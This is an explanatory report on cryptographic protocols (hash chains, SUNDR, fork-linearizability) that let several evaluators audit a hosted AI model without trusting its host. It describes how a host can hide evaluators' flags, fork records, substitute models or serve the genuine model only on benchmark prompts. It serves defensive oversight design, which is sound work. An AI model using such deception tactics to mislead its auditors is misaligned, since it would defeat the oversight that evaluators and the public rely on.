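# How several monitors can audit a hosted AI model without trusting the host

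## What monitors need to check and what a host can hide

Auditing a hosted AI model means checking the behaviour and history of a model that runs on somebody else's computers. Developers of the most capable language models mostly keep the weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's answers) on servers they control, and let everyone else send queries over a network. An outside evaluator therefore depends on the developer for access to the model, and often also for records of which version is in service, what earlier evaluators found, and which problems remain open.

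Several evaluators examining the same model can benefit from keeping a shared record of their work. This record is an ordered list of entries about the deployed model, such as version identifiers, test reports, open problems and approvals. The host is the provider that runs the model, and a monitor is any evaluator, auditor or regulator that reads the record and adds to it. In the simplest arrangement, the host also stores the list, since it already runs the servers. A dishonest host, or an honest one whose systems an intruder controls, can then show different monitors different lists. It can also run a different model from the one in the list.

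Much of the theory comes from research on cloud storage. In *Verifying the Consistency of Remote Untrusted Services with Conflict-Free Operations*, Cachin and Ohrimenko (2018) consider a group of clients who trust one another and share data, such as a wiki or a document archive, on a remote server they do not fully trust. Their server corresponds to the host and their clients to the monitors. They had collaboration software in mind, and this report applies their model to AI audits only as an illustration.

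### Different versions under one name

Evaluators already routinely test different versions of one model. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, had limited-time access to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the model's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May METR added the result to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labelled "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", and cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

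The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two successive checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which are saved states of the model from different points in its development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the first checkpoint completed 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. That checkpoint never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer checkpoint completed 6 of 10 attempts at the first simulation and 3 of 10 at the second.

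Ten attempts is a small sample, and two batches of runs on the same unchanged model could easily differ by three completions, but broader evidence points the same way. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed the later version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and the early one very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the public disagreement over whether Mythos was a real advance came from people discussing different versions. The labels added to the confusion, because AISI published its results for Epoch AI's "April" version in May, while AISI's own April report covered the earlier version. Developers keep improving a model up to its release and evaluators test what they receive, so none of this implies misconduct. But a second evaluator cannot tell from a name such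 as "Mythos Preview" whether a first evaluator's findings apply to the model they are testing.

The case of Llama 4 was more contentious. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model the public could download. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name ended in "Experimental". AI News reported that when LMArena scored the unmodified Maverick, it ranked below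 several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted as many as 27 Meta variants in private testing on Chatbot Arena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. The leaderboard's operators did not require providers to publish every score, and nothing guaranteed that the version listed was the one behind the provider's public interface. The operators officially listed 47 models as retired, but the paper found that 205 of 243 public models had been dropped without notice. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest. Their first recommendation was to make every score permanent on submission, with no option to retract it. Several monitors of one host would also want a record from which nobody can quietly remove an entry.

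There may soon be more such monitors. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported both commitments that month in "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...". An embedded evaluator can see more than one who can only query the model, but may still have to take the company's word for which files are used to answer the public's queries and what evaluators from another institution have recorded.

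### Two separate questions

Monitors need to check whether they all see the same record and whether the model the host serves matches that record. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, though they are easy to confuse because a dishonest host can exploit either.

In the Llama 4 case, every visitor to the leaderboard could see the same entry and score, but the entry didn't match the model people could obtain. Conversely, a host may run for everybody exactly the model it declared, and still keep one monitor from learning that another has found a dangerous fault in it. The storage protocols help monitors confirm that they all see the same record, but that record could still contain a false statement about the model.

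A small example makes the possibilities concrete. Three monitors, A, B and C, follow one deployed model. The record has three entries:

1. C, say a regulator, enters the identifier of the version that the host has declared.
2. A enters a test report with no serious findings.
3. B enters a flag: the model gave usable help with a task that it should refuse.

The host shows B all three entries but shows A only the first two. A, who has to decide whether to approve wider deployment, doesn't see the flag. Hiding a flag is one of several ways a host can mislead monitors.

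| What the host does | In the example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an entry | It leaves B's flag out of the record | The record |
| Reorders entries | It puts A's later approval ahead of B's flag, as if nobody had yet objected | The record |
| Rolls back | After a restart it presents the old two-entry record as the current one | The record |
| Equivocates | It shows B three entries and A two | The record |
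| Substitutes the model | It serves a model other than the one that C entered | The match between model and record |
| Refuses service | It stops answering A, or never accepts B's flag | Whether monitors can work at all |

These acts overlap. If the host hides the flag from A but shows it to B, that is both an omission and an equivocation. Hiding it from A, B and C would be only an omission, and B would immediately notice that its own entry was missing.

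Substitution takes several forms, which Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out for paid query services. The provider may swap in a smaller model of the same family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, i.e. one that stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing cost. The reason can be as innocent as a busy server. To make detection harder, the provider can send a fraction p of queries to the advertised model and the rest to the substitute, so that users receive answers from the mixture

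P(mixed) = p · P(advertised) + (1 − p) · P(substitute).

A host can also recognise prompts from well-known benchmarks and use the genuine model only for those. A monitor who relies on these benchmarks would then test a different model from the one the public uses. Statistical tests can detect some substitutions, but Cai and colleagues found that they often miss subtle ones.

### Digests, signatures and hash chains

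A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, its digest, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same digest. If C's entry is the digest of the model's weights, it identifies them far more exactly than a product name does. Changing a single weight or quantizing the model produces an unrelated digest, even if the answers hardly change. A digest of the weights alone doesn't cover the system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider places before a user's text) or any filters on the output. A monitor also needs the weights to compute the digest. Without them, C can record what the host declared, and all three monitors can confirm that they hold the same declaration, but none can confirm that it is true.

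A digital signature ties an entry to its author. B signs the flag with a secret key, and anyone with B's public key can verify that B signed that exact text. The host therefore cannot invent a favourable report in B's name or soften the wording of the flag.

The host can still leave the flag out. A can check signatures only on the entries it receives, and the two that arrive have valid signatures. Numbering each author's entries helps a little, because A would notice if B's fifth entry arrived without the fourth, but a host that withholds B's latest entry leaves no gap in the numbers.

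A hash chain commits each entry to everything before it. Starting from a fixed value h(0), the monitors compute

h(k) = H(h(k−1), entry, k, author),

where H is the hash function and k the entry's position. Cachin and Ohrimenko use the same construction. For the example it gives:

- h(1) = H(h(0), version digest, 1, C)
- h(2) = H(h(1), A's report, 2, A)
- h(3) = H(h(2), B's flag, 3, B)

If two monitors have the same h(3), they have the same three entries, by the same authors, in the same order. They can check this by comparing one short string, however long the record is.

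The chain does not stop the host from hiding the flag from A either. The host can send A only the first two entries, and A will recompute h(2) and find it correct. If A then enters an approval, A's chain continues with h′(3) = H(h(2), A's approval, 3, A), while B's copy has the flag at position 3. Both chains are valid, but they differ after the second entry. The point where the host makes two histories diverge is called a fork.

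If each monitor signs the current chain value along with every new entry, B's next entry will carry a value that depends on the flag. If the host passes that entry on to A, A will compute a different value and detect the deception. To avoid detection, the host must withhold from A everything that B writes from then on. This is the idea behind fork-linearizability, a guarantee that researchers first developed for a storage system named SUNDR.

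### What counts as a correct answer

To tell whether the host has answered wrongly, monitors need a definition of a correct answer that applies when several of them act at once. The usual standard is linearizability. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) describes it roughly as the condition that each operation appears to take effect instantaneously at some moment between its start and its end.

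More exactly, a history is linearizable if one can arrange all its completed operations in a single sequence where each answer is the one the record would have given had the operations run one at a time in that order, and where any operation that finished before another began comes before it. Suppose B writes its flag to the record at 10:00 and receives confirmation before A starts to read the record at 10:05. The answer A gets must include the flag. If A's read overlaps with B's write, the answer may include the flag or omit it, since the sequence can place A's read before or after B's write.

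Linearizability is a consistency condition that rules out wrong answers, but a host that never answered anybody would satisfy it. Liveness conditions require operations to eventually finish, and the strongest one in common use here is wait-freedom. A protocol is wait-free if, with a correct host, every operation by every monitor completes, whatever the other monitors do. For example, if A's computer fails halfway through filing a report, B must still be able to enter the flag, so a protocol that locks the record until A comes back is not wait-free.

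A system cannot always guarantee both consistency and liveness, even when everyone is honest. Viotti and Vukolić summarise the CAP theorem, under which a distributed storage system split by a network failure must give up either linearizability or availability. Dishonesty restricts the possible guarantees further. Monitors can sometimes preserve linearizability by outvoting a faulty storage provider if there are several, but not if there is only one and it is untrusted. Designers therefore aim for linearizability while a single host behaves correctly, and for a weaker guarantee that still limits the damage when it does not.

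### What A cannot find out alone

The storage literature usually assumes an asynchronous network, in which messages between correct parties eventually arrive but there is no known limit on the delay. It also usually assumes that the monitors honestly follow the protocol, and that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same digest. The host is either correct or Byzantine, meaning that it may depart from the protocol in any way, through malice or error. The monitors also need one another's genuine public keys. If monitor A got monitor B's key from the host, the host could supply a false key and write B's entries itself.

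Of these assumptions, honesty among monitors is the hardest to meet in AI audits, because an evaluator may depend on the host for income or access. But even if all of them hold, A cannot detect the missing flag without some contact with B. Suppose that A reads the record on Tuesday. The host may be hiding a flag that B entered on Monday, or the host may be honest and B has not written anything yet. A receives the same messages in both cases: two entries, valid signatures and a correct h(2). A must therefore reach the same verdict in both, whatever procedure it follows, and if it raises an alarm against the dishonest host, it also accuses the honest one. Stronger cryptography would not change this, because the host is withholding a message rather than forging one.

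The monitors might agree to each post an entry every Friday, even if only to report no news. Silence from B would then give A grounds for suspicion but not proof, since B may have missed the date or the network may be slow.

A and B can detect the split by communicating over a channel the host does not control. If they read out their chain values for position 3 by telephone, they discover that the values differ. Delay cannot explain the difference, because if A were only behind and still held h(2), B would find the same h(2) in its own history. Viotti and Vukolić note that any available means of communication between the separated parties will do, and Cachin and Ohrimenko suggest a periodic exchange over a low-bandwidth channel. The differing values are enough to convince A and B, but to convince a court that trusts neither of them, they would also need the host's signature on each of the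 two histories.

No protocol can force a host to respond. The host can switch off the server, ignore A's requests or keep B's flag waiting indefinitely, and in an asynchronous network A and B cannot tell a refusal from a long delay. The pressure to respond has to come from a contract, a regulator or the threat of publicity. In the storage setting, Cachin and Ohrimenko expect clients who catch a faulty server to recover their data and move to another provider. Monitors who keep their own copies of the record could do the same, but they could not take the model with them because only the host has the weights.

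## SUNDR: making a hidden update permanent and detectable

SUNDR, short for Secure Untrusted Data Repository, is a network file system whose users do not have to trust the server that stores their files. David Mazières and Dennis Shasha of New York University published the underlying protocol in 2002, and with two colleagues they presented a working system in 2004. They intended it mainly for shared source code. In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues cite a 2003 break-in in which an intruder took over the main servers of Debian, a free operating system. The project had to freeze development for several days while administrators searched for damage by hand. Keybase, a messaging and file-sharing service, later drew directly on SUNDR, according to MIT's lecture notes *6.5840 2024 Lecture 21* (2024). SUNDR's designers did not build it for AI audits, so the monitors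 and flags below are only illustrative.

No protocol can stop a server from hiding one user's latest change from another. But under Mazières and Shasha's protocol, a host that hides a single entry of B's from A must also hide all their later entries from each other to avoid detection. Mazières and Shasha called this guarantee fork consistency, and later authors also call it fork-linearizability. The slides for *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* describe the aim as magnifying subtle failures into ones that users will readily notice.

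### A signed history under a single lock

Li and colleagues introduce the protocol through a deliberately inefficient version, which they call the straw man. The host keeps a complete list of all operations, including reads, and a lock that only one monitor can hold at a time. To read or write anything, a monitor goes through four steps:

1. It takes the lock and downloads the whole list.
2. It checks the latest signature of every monitor, and checks that its own previous operation is still in the list.
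3. It replays the list to work out the current contents, rejecting any change whose author had no permission to make it.
4. It appends its new operation, signs the entire list, sends the result to the host and releases the lock.

Each signature covers everything that came before it, so a reader needs only the latest one from each monitor. The host cannot remove, reorder or insert entries in the middle of the list without invalidating a signature. It can only cut entries off the end, no further back than the reader's own last operation.

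In the running example, C has declared a version, A has filed a report and B has entered the flag. When A later reads the record, the host sends only the first two entries. Both are genuine and one is A's own report, so A signs a history of three operations ending with its read. B has already signed a history of three operations ending with the flag, so neither history continues the other.

Suppose B now enters a follow-up report. B's signature on the report also covers the flag, so the host cannot show A the report without the flag. The host cannot show A both entries either, because A rejects any history that lacks its own last operation, and the history B signed doesn't contain A's read. B will reject anything A signs from now on for the same reason. To keep the flag hidden from A, the host has to show A a record in which B never writes again.

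The guarantee depends on recording reads, though doing so may seem wasteful. MIT's *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, an earlier set of lecture notes, describes an attack that would work if reads were not recorded. The host could hide the flag while A decided whether to approve wider deployment, then reveal it on A's next visit as if it had just arrived. Unless B had dated the flag, A could not tell that it was older than the decision.

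### Hash trees and version numbers

Sending the complete history for every operation is impractical, so in the real system each user signs a summary of the current state instead.

The summary starts with a hash tree, which condenses all of one monitor's files into a single short value. The software splits each file into blocks, hashes each block, and lists the hashes in a small record for that file. It then hashes the records and combines those hashes in layers until one value remains at the top. Changing any byte of any file changes the top value. A monitor who has B's top value can fetch one block of a report and check it against the hashes on the path to the top, without downloading the rest. The 2004 system used the hash function SHA-1, which cryptographers no longer consider safe.

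After each operation, a monitor signs a version structure, which holds its top value and a list of version numbers, one per monitor. Each number is how many of that monitor's operations the signer has taken into account. When A begins an operation, the host sends it every monitor's latest version structure. A copies each monitor's current number and adds one to its own. Before signing, A checks that its own previous structure is among those it received and that all the structures, including the new one, fit into a single order.

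For two version structures x and y, x ≤ y means that x[p] ≤ y[p] for every monitor p. If A finds a pair for which neither x ≤ y nor y ≤ x holds, the host has forked the record. The running example produces these numbers:

| Operation | Signed by | Version numbers (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of the version | C | (0, 0, 1) |
| Test report | A | (1, 0, 1) |
| Flag | B | (1, 1, 1) |
| Read, with the flag hidden | A | (2, 0, 1) |
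| Follow-up report | B | (1, 2, 1) |

The first three rows are in order. A's read fits after A's report but not after the flag, because its number for A is higher than the flag's and its number for B is lower. If the host later sends A the structure for B's follow-up, A compares (2, 0, 1) with (1, 2, 1) and finds the same contradiction. Waiting doesn't help the host, because B's structures will keep showing 1 for A until B accepts A's read, and B would refuse it for the same reason.

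The finished system also removes the global lock. Users announce each operation in a signed notice before carrying it out, so most operations can run at the same time. A user who opens a file that someone else is changing still has to wait.

### The formal guarantee

Cachin, shelat and Shraer (2007), in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, state the guarantee precisely. A history is fork-linearizable if, for each monitor i, one can select some of the completed operations and arrange them in a sequence πᵢ, the monitor's view, so that:

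1. πᵢ contains every operation that monitor i completed.
2. πᵢ respects real time: if one of its operations finished before another began, it comes first.
3. Every answer in πᵢ is correct, given the operations before it.
4. If an operation is in both πᵢ and πⱼ, exactly the same operations precede it, in the same order, in both views.

The first three conditions make each view linearizable on its own. The fourth is the no-join rule, named in *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure* (Li, 2006). When all the views are the same, the whole history is linearizable, as it should be with an honest host.

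In the example, A's view consists of C's declaration, A's report and A's read. B's view consists of the declaration, A's report, the flag and the follow-up. B entered the flag before A read the record, but this doesn't violate the second condition because A's view doesn't contain the flag. The two views share the declaration and A's report, and the same operations come before each of these in both views, so the history is fork-linearizable even though the host has lied.

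If the host now shows B's follow-up to A, no arrangement satisfies all four conditions. If A's view contains the follow-up without the flag, it breaks the no-join rule, because the flag precedes the follow-up in B's view. If A's view contains both, the flag must come before A's read in real-time order, so the read returned a wrong answer.

The histories form a tree whose trunk runs from C's declaration to A's report, where it splits. One branch begins with A's read and the other with B's flag. C's only operation is on the trunk, so the host can still put C on either branch, but once C reads or writes on one, C has to stay on it. A branch shared by several monitors can split again, but branches never rejoin. With three monitors, the host could end up maintaining three separate records, and each monitor would see what looked like a normal record to which the other two had stopped contributing.

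### How one comparison checks the whole past

If A and B compare digests by telephone, they will discover the fork. Because of the no-join rule, the comparison also checks everything that happened earlier. Li explains that two users who have each seen the other's latest operation must also have seen all of each other's earlier operations, in the same order. A single matching comparison in December therefore rules out any fork between A and B since January. Without the rule, the host could hide the flag in March while A made its decision and put it back in April, and the records would still match in December.

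For the check, A reads out the digest of its latest version structure, and B asks the host for the current record and looks for that structure in it. If the host can produce it in a record that passes B's checks, A's and B's histories agree up to that operation. Otherwise, they are on different branches. The result doesn't cover anything B has written since, which A may not have read yet, so A has to check B's latest digest too. It also doesn't cover C, whom the host may have put on a separate branch. To rule out branches across the whole group, every monitor has to find every other monitor's latest operation in its own history.

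If the monitors never compare what they have seen, the deception can last indefinitely. All the signatures on A's branch are valid and the version numbers are in order. A notices only that B has gone quiet, which may just mean that B is idle. Mazières and colleagues expect that people who work together will discover the deception in ordinary conversation, for instance when B mentions a flag that A has never seen. That is plausible for programmers on one project, but less so for a regulator and a rival evaluator who seldom talk.

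Li and colleagues propose an automatic alternative, a trusted machine called a "time stamp box" that updates one file through SUNDR every five seconds. Two monitors who both see its latest update know that the host can have shown them different histories for at most the last five seconds. To continue a fork, the host would have to withhold the box's updates from one of them, and that monitor would notice a gap in such a regular series far more easily than silence from a human colleague. The monitors can keep working if the box fails, because it never handles their requests, but somebody they all trust has to run it. Regular exchanges between the monitors themselves can serve the same purpose, and a later protocol named FAUST includes them.

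### Speed and message size

Li and colleagues compared SUNDR with versions 2 and 3 of NFS, a widely used network file system that requires users to trust the server. They ran the tests on 3 GHz Pentium IV computers connected by a fast local network, and gave NFS the faster disks so that the comparison would not favor SUNDR. They also tested a second configuration of SUNDR, which saved its small consistency records without waiting for the disk, to imitate a server with memory that survives a power cut.

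SUNDR performed well in the basic tests. Its faster configuration created a small file in about 6 milliseconds, roughly the same as NFS. Signing took about 0.15 milliseconds and verifying a signature 0.1, so exchanging messages with the server took longer than the cryptography. When two clients each created 300 files in the same directory at once, SUNDR averaged 4.60 seconds and NFS version 3 averaged 4.26. When the clients used separate directories, SUNDR was faster, averaging 2.94 seconds compared with 4.05 for NFS.

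The closest test to a shared record used CVS, then a common program for managing source code. One client imported 717 files, two clients checked out copies, the first committed changes to 549 files, and the second updated its copy. The times are in seconds, and the last row is for CVS over SSH, an encrypted remote connection:

| System | Import | Checkout | Commit | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
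| SUNDR | 13.0 | 13.5 | 38.9 | 19.1 |
| SUNDR, faster configuration | 10.0 | 11.5 | 32.8 | 15.9 |
| NFS version 3 | 4.9 | 11.6 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| SSH | 7.0 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Commits were slow because CVS opens and closes each file several times in quick succession, and every opening triggers another round of SUNDR's consistency protocol. Monitors who add a few entries a day would hardly notice such delays. But the tests with several clients at once used at most three, so they provide little evidence about large groups.

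The protocol's message size grows with the square of the number of clients, because with n clients the host sends n version structures that each contain n numbers. Cachin and colleagues assume four bytes per number, so each operation takes 4n² bytes, or about 380 megabytes for 10,000 clients. Li and colleagues point out that the host can omit most of this if few users have been active since the client's last operation. Even without this saving, twenty monitors would need only 1,600 bytes per operation, plus signatures.

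Cachin and colleagues reduced the 380 megabytes to 40 kilobytes with a protocol that sends only the version numbers from the most recent operation. They acknowledge that dishonest clients could collude with the server to exploit weaknesses in this protocol, and that SUNDR's full set of version structures prevents some of these attacks. A small group of evaluators, some of whom may depend on the host for income, would probably do better to keep SUNDR's larger messages.

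### Why monitors cannot get more, and what they still lack

Li and colleagues call fork consistency "the strongest notion of integrity possible without on-line trusted parties". They argue informally that no protocol can expose a host that hides an absent user's latest work, and that this is the only attack on the record's integrity or consistency that can go undetected under SUNDR.

Cachin and colleagues show that sequential consistency, a weaker standard than linearizability, cannot be guaranteed either. It requires one common order of operations that keeps each monitor's own operations in sequence, but it ignores real time between monitors. Suppose A files an approval and then looks in B's file, where the host shows nothing. B files a flag and then looks in A's file, where the host also shows nothing. In a common order, A's look would have to come before B's flag, and B's look before A's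 approval. But each monitor filed before looking, so no such order exists. The host can always do this to two monitors who have no other contact. Fork-linearizability allows it, but the host must then keep A and B on separate branches permanently.

Detection may come too late, because the host may have deployed the model on the strength of A's approval before A learns of B's flag. SUNDR also has no procedure for repairing a forked record. Li and colleagues suggest that programmers could combine divergent copies with the merging tools in CVS, but accept that some conflicts need application-specific solutions. Monitors could easily copy B's flag into A's record, but they would have to reconsider an approval that A gave without knowing about the flag. Bilbro's *Trust and Consistency in Distributed Systems* describes SPORC, a later system for group editing that lets users switch to a new server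 and recover a consistent state.

The guarantee also relies on each monitor remembering its own last operation. An evaluator who restores a laptop from an old backup may accept an old record as current, and colleagues who share a signing key must also share the latest version number. If a monitor sides with the host or loses its key, the host can rewrite that monitor's reports, but the honest monitors' entries stay protected.

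A fork may also be hard to prove to outsiders, because the two incompatible version structures carry the signatures of A and B but not the host's.

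## Two impossibility proofs: why monitors must sometimes wait

In the finished SUNDR system, a monitor who opens a file still has to wait if another monitor is in the middle of changing it. In 2007 Cachin and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid such delays entirely if it guarantees fork-linearizability against a dishonest host. Even when the host is honest, there are situations in which one monitor cannot finish an operation until another monitor does something, so no such protocol is wait-free. This is true even for a record that consists of a single file, which one monitor writes and another reads.

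### Reading while another monitor writes

Suppose B starts to enter a flag in its file, which so far contains only an older report. B and the host must exchange several messages to enter the flag, and A reads B's file after each reply the host sends to B. Suppose also that the protocol is wait-free, so each of A's reads finishes without any further step by B.

A's first read happens before B has begun, so it returns only the older report. A's last read happens after the host has sent B its final reply. This read must return the flag, because B may have finished by then, A cannot tell whether it has, and omitting the flag could break linearizability even with an honest host. The series must therefore contain two consecutive reads where the first misses the flag and the second returns it. The host receives only one message from B between those two reads, and the contents of that message cannot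 depend on the first read.

A dishonest host can exploit this by saving a copy of its state just before the two reads, then letting B finish entering the flag as if A had stopped reading. The host then goes back to the saved copy and answers A's first read without the flag. Next, it applies B's one message to the copy, so A's second read returns the flag. A gets the same answers that an honest host would have given while B was writing. B notices nothing, because A appeared to be idle.

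But B had finished before A began either read. A's second read returned the flag, so A's view must contain it. Real-time order requires that view to place the flag before A's first read, which did not return it. No valid view exists for A, so the protocol was not fork-linearizable after all. SUNDR avoids the contradiction by making A's read wait until B has finished.

### A weaker guarantee that seemed to avoid the problem

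The argument depends on real-time order between different monitors. In 2006, while studying encrypted files on untrusted servers, Oprea and Reiter had defined a weaker guarantee without that requirement, called fork sequential consistency. It keeps the other conditions of fork-linearizability, including the no-join rule, but a view only has to preserve the order in which each monitor performed its own operations. This definition allows the host's trick, because both views can place B's flag between A's two reads, and B has seen nothing that contradicts that order. Cachin and colleagues therefore thought in 2007 that wait-free protocols might still be possible under the weaker guarantee.

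*Fork Sequential Consistency is Blocking* (Cachin, Keidar and Shraer 2018, first published in a journal in 2009) proved that any protocol that guarantees fork sequential consistency must sometimes give up either sequential consistency or wait-freedom, even with an honest host. The proof needs two files instead of one. B now reads something of A's as well, and what B reads determines where B's own entry can go in the order.

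### The three executions

Let A and B each have a file that both can read but only its owner can write. In each round, A publishes a new numbered verdict in its own file and then reads B's file. B publishes a single verdict and then reads A's file. Suppose, for contradiction, that some protocol provides everything the theorem rules out.

**Execution alpha.** The host is honest. A completes two rounds and finds B's file empty both times. B then begins to publish its verdict. The network delays each message B sends to the host until A has completed one more round. Because the protocol is wait-free, all of A's operations and B's publish operation still finish. A keeps running rounds until it finds B's verdict.

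This cannot happen before round 4, because B's first message reaches the host only after round 3. We assume it happens in round 4. For a later round z, the same argument works with z, z−1 and z−2 in place of 4, 3 and 2. Between the start of round 3 and the end of round 4, the host receives at most one message from B, and B sent it before round 3 began.

**Execution beta.** The host is honest again, and everything happens as in alpha until the end of round 2, when A stops for good. B finishes publishing its verdict without help from A, then reads A's file and gets verdict 2. In the original proof, B reads repeatedly until verdict 2 appears, but *Reliable Collaboration Using Unreliable Storage* (Shraer, 2010) showed that a single read is enough. A's second read found B's file empty, so any common order puts B's verdict after that read. B's read comes after its verdict, when A's latest verdict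 is number 2.

In **execution gamma**, the host is dishonest. Gamma is the same as alpha and beta up to the start of round 3. The host then continues from that state in two separate copies. Toward B, it behaves as in beta and hides rounds 3 and 4. Toward A, it behaves as in alpha, which it can do without forging anything because it already has the one message from B that it needs.

| Execution | Host | What A sees | What B sees |
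|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Honest | B's file is empty in rounds 1 to 3 and contains B's verdict in round 4 | B publishes its verdict over a slow network |
| Beta | Honest | B's file is empty in rounds 1 and 2, and then A stops | B publishes its verdict, then reads A's verdict 2 |
| Gamma | Dishonest | The same as in alpha | The same as in beta |

A receives exactly the same messages in gamma as in alpha, and B exactly the same as in beta. If either of them raised an alarm in gamma, it would also raise one against an honest host. Both therefore finish their work normally, and the protocol must supply a valid view for each. It cannot:

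1. A found B's file empty in round 3 and found the verdict in round 4. In A's view, B's verdict must come between those two reads.
2. A published verdict 3 before its third read. In A's view, verdict 3 therefore comes before B's verdict.
3. B's verdict is also in B's view, since B published it. By the no-join rule, the same operations precede it there, including A's verdicts 2 and 3 in that order.
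4. B read A's file after publishing its own verdict. In B's view this read comes after verdict 3, so it cannot correctly return verdict 2, but verdict 2 is what B received.

Suppose verdict 2 is an approval and verdict 3 withdraws it. A's record then suggests that B published its verdict after the withdrawal, but B has seen only the approval. A protocol that makes monitors wait avoids this problem. In alpha, A's fourth read would wait until B had finished, and B's final signed message would show how many of A's operations B had taken into account.

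Shraer proved the same limit for fork-\*-linearizability, another relaxation, which lets two separated monitors see one more of each other's operations before the split shows. All the forking guarantees defined up to then therefore require some waiting.

### What the theorems assume and leave open

Both theorems assume an asynchronous network, in which A cannot tell whether B has crashed or just has a slow connection. If messages always arrived within a known time, A could wait that long and then safely conclude that B had crashed. The theorems also assume that monitors cannot contact each other directly. A telephone line would help them discover a fork, but it wouldn't by itself remove the waiting, because if A had to call B before finishing a read, A would still depend on B to answer.

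The single host can return to an earlier state and continue from it twice. Suitable hardware could prevent that. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) describe counters that can only increase and that keep their value through a restart. Protected software on the host's machine stores the counter value with its data, so it can detect when the host returns old data. Such counters take several milliseconds per step and tie the service to one machine. If the machine crashes between raising the counter and saving the data, the software may also wrongly report that an honest host cheated. Brandenburger and colleagues decided against relying on these counters, and they treat the blocking as inherent in fork-linearizability.

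The theorems show that waiting is sometimes unavoidable, but not that it is common. If monitors never work at the same moment, nobody has to wait. Designers can also weaken the guarantee, as *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage* (Cachin, Keidar and Shraer, 2011) does with its FAUST protocol. Cachin and Ohrimenko kept fork-linearizability but let non-conflicting operations run at the same time. Similarly, the storage system in *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* (2015) never aborts an operation when clients take turns. More simply, designers can accept the limit and handle collisions with either locks or aborts.

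### Locks

Cachin and colleagues included two protocols in their 2007 paper, both with messages that grow only in proportion to the number of monitors. The simpler one, the lock-step protocol, works as follows:

1. A sends the host a request to read or write.
2. The host replies with the version numbers of the latest operation, signed by the monitor who performed it. If A wants to read B's file, the host adds the contents with B's signature.
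3. A checks the signatures. It also checks that none of the numbers is lower than in its own last operation, and that its own number hasn't changed.
4. A adds one to its own number, signs the new list and sends it to the host.

Between the second step and the fourth, the host accepts no requests from any monitor but A. If A's computer crashes in that interval, no other monitor can proceed, whichever file it wants to use.

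In the concurrent protocol, writes never wait, and a read waits only for an unfinished write to the same file. To make this safe, each monitor signs an announcement before it starts an operation, and the host passes on the announcements of all unfinished operations. From these, monitor A works out which version numbers each unfinished operation should end with, and it signs a hash of that prediction together with its own entry. When monitor B later finishes one of these operations and signs its actual version numbers, other monitors compare them with A's prediction, and a mismatch shows that the host misbehaved.

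These protocols come from research on shared documents, and applying them to audits is again only an illustration. *VCT* (2026) describes a system that uses fork detection to make transcripts of conversations with a language model verifiable. The system compares signed digests between one user's devices, whereas an audit record has several users, one of whom can make the others wait.

Suppose A has to sign off on wider deployment by Friday evening and must first read every other monitor's file. On Friday afternoon B announces a new entry but loses its connection before sending the final message. Under the concurrent protocol A can still read C's file, but its read of B's file hangs until B is back online, perhaps on Monday. The host has done nothing wrong, but A cannot be sure of that, because a dishonest host could hold back B's finished entry and blame B. B's signed announcement would prove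 that B had started the entry, but not that B had yet to finish it.

Such a delay should be rare if software handles the whole exchange. SUNDR's designers timed signature operations at a fraction of a millisecond each, so B would normally hold the file for only about as long as a few messages take to travel. A delay is much more likely if a person has to approve the final signature, or if B's software announces the entry before B has written the report. Evaluators should announce an entry only when the report is ready to send.

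The host could also cancel unfinished entries after, say, an hour. But B may only be slow, and its final message could arrive after A has gone ahead without it. The host would then have to reject B's entry, and B would have to resubmit it.

### Aborts

*Abortable Fork-Linearizable Storage* (Majuntke, Dobre and colleagues, 2009) presents two protocols that use no locks. An operation may fail, in which case the monitor has to retry it. The monitor announces each operation in one round and sends the signed result in a second. If another monitor's announcement reaches the host between the two rounds, the host aborts the earlier operation and lets the newer one continue.

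Giving way to the newcomer stops a crashed monitor from blocking everybody else, though it may seem unfair. In the Friday example, A's read goes through at once and returns B's file without the new entry. When B reconnects on Monday, it learns that its entry has failed and submits it again.

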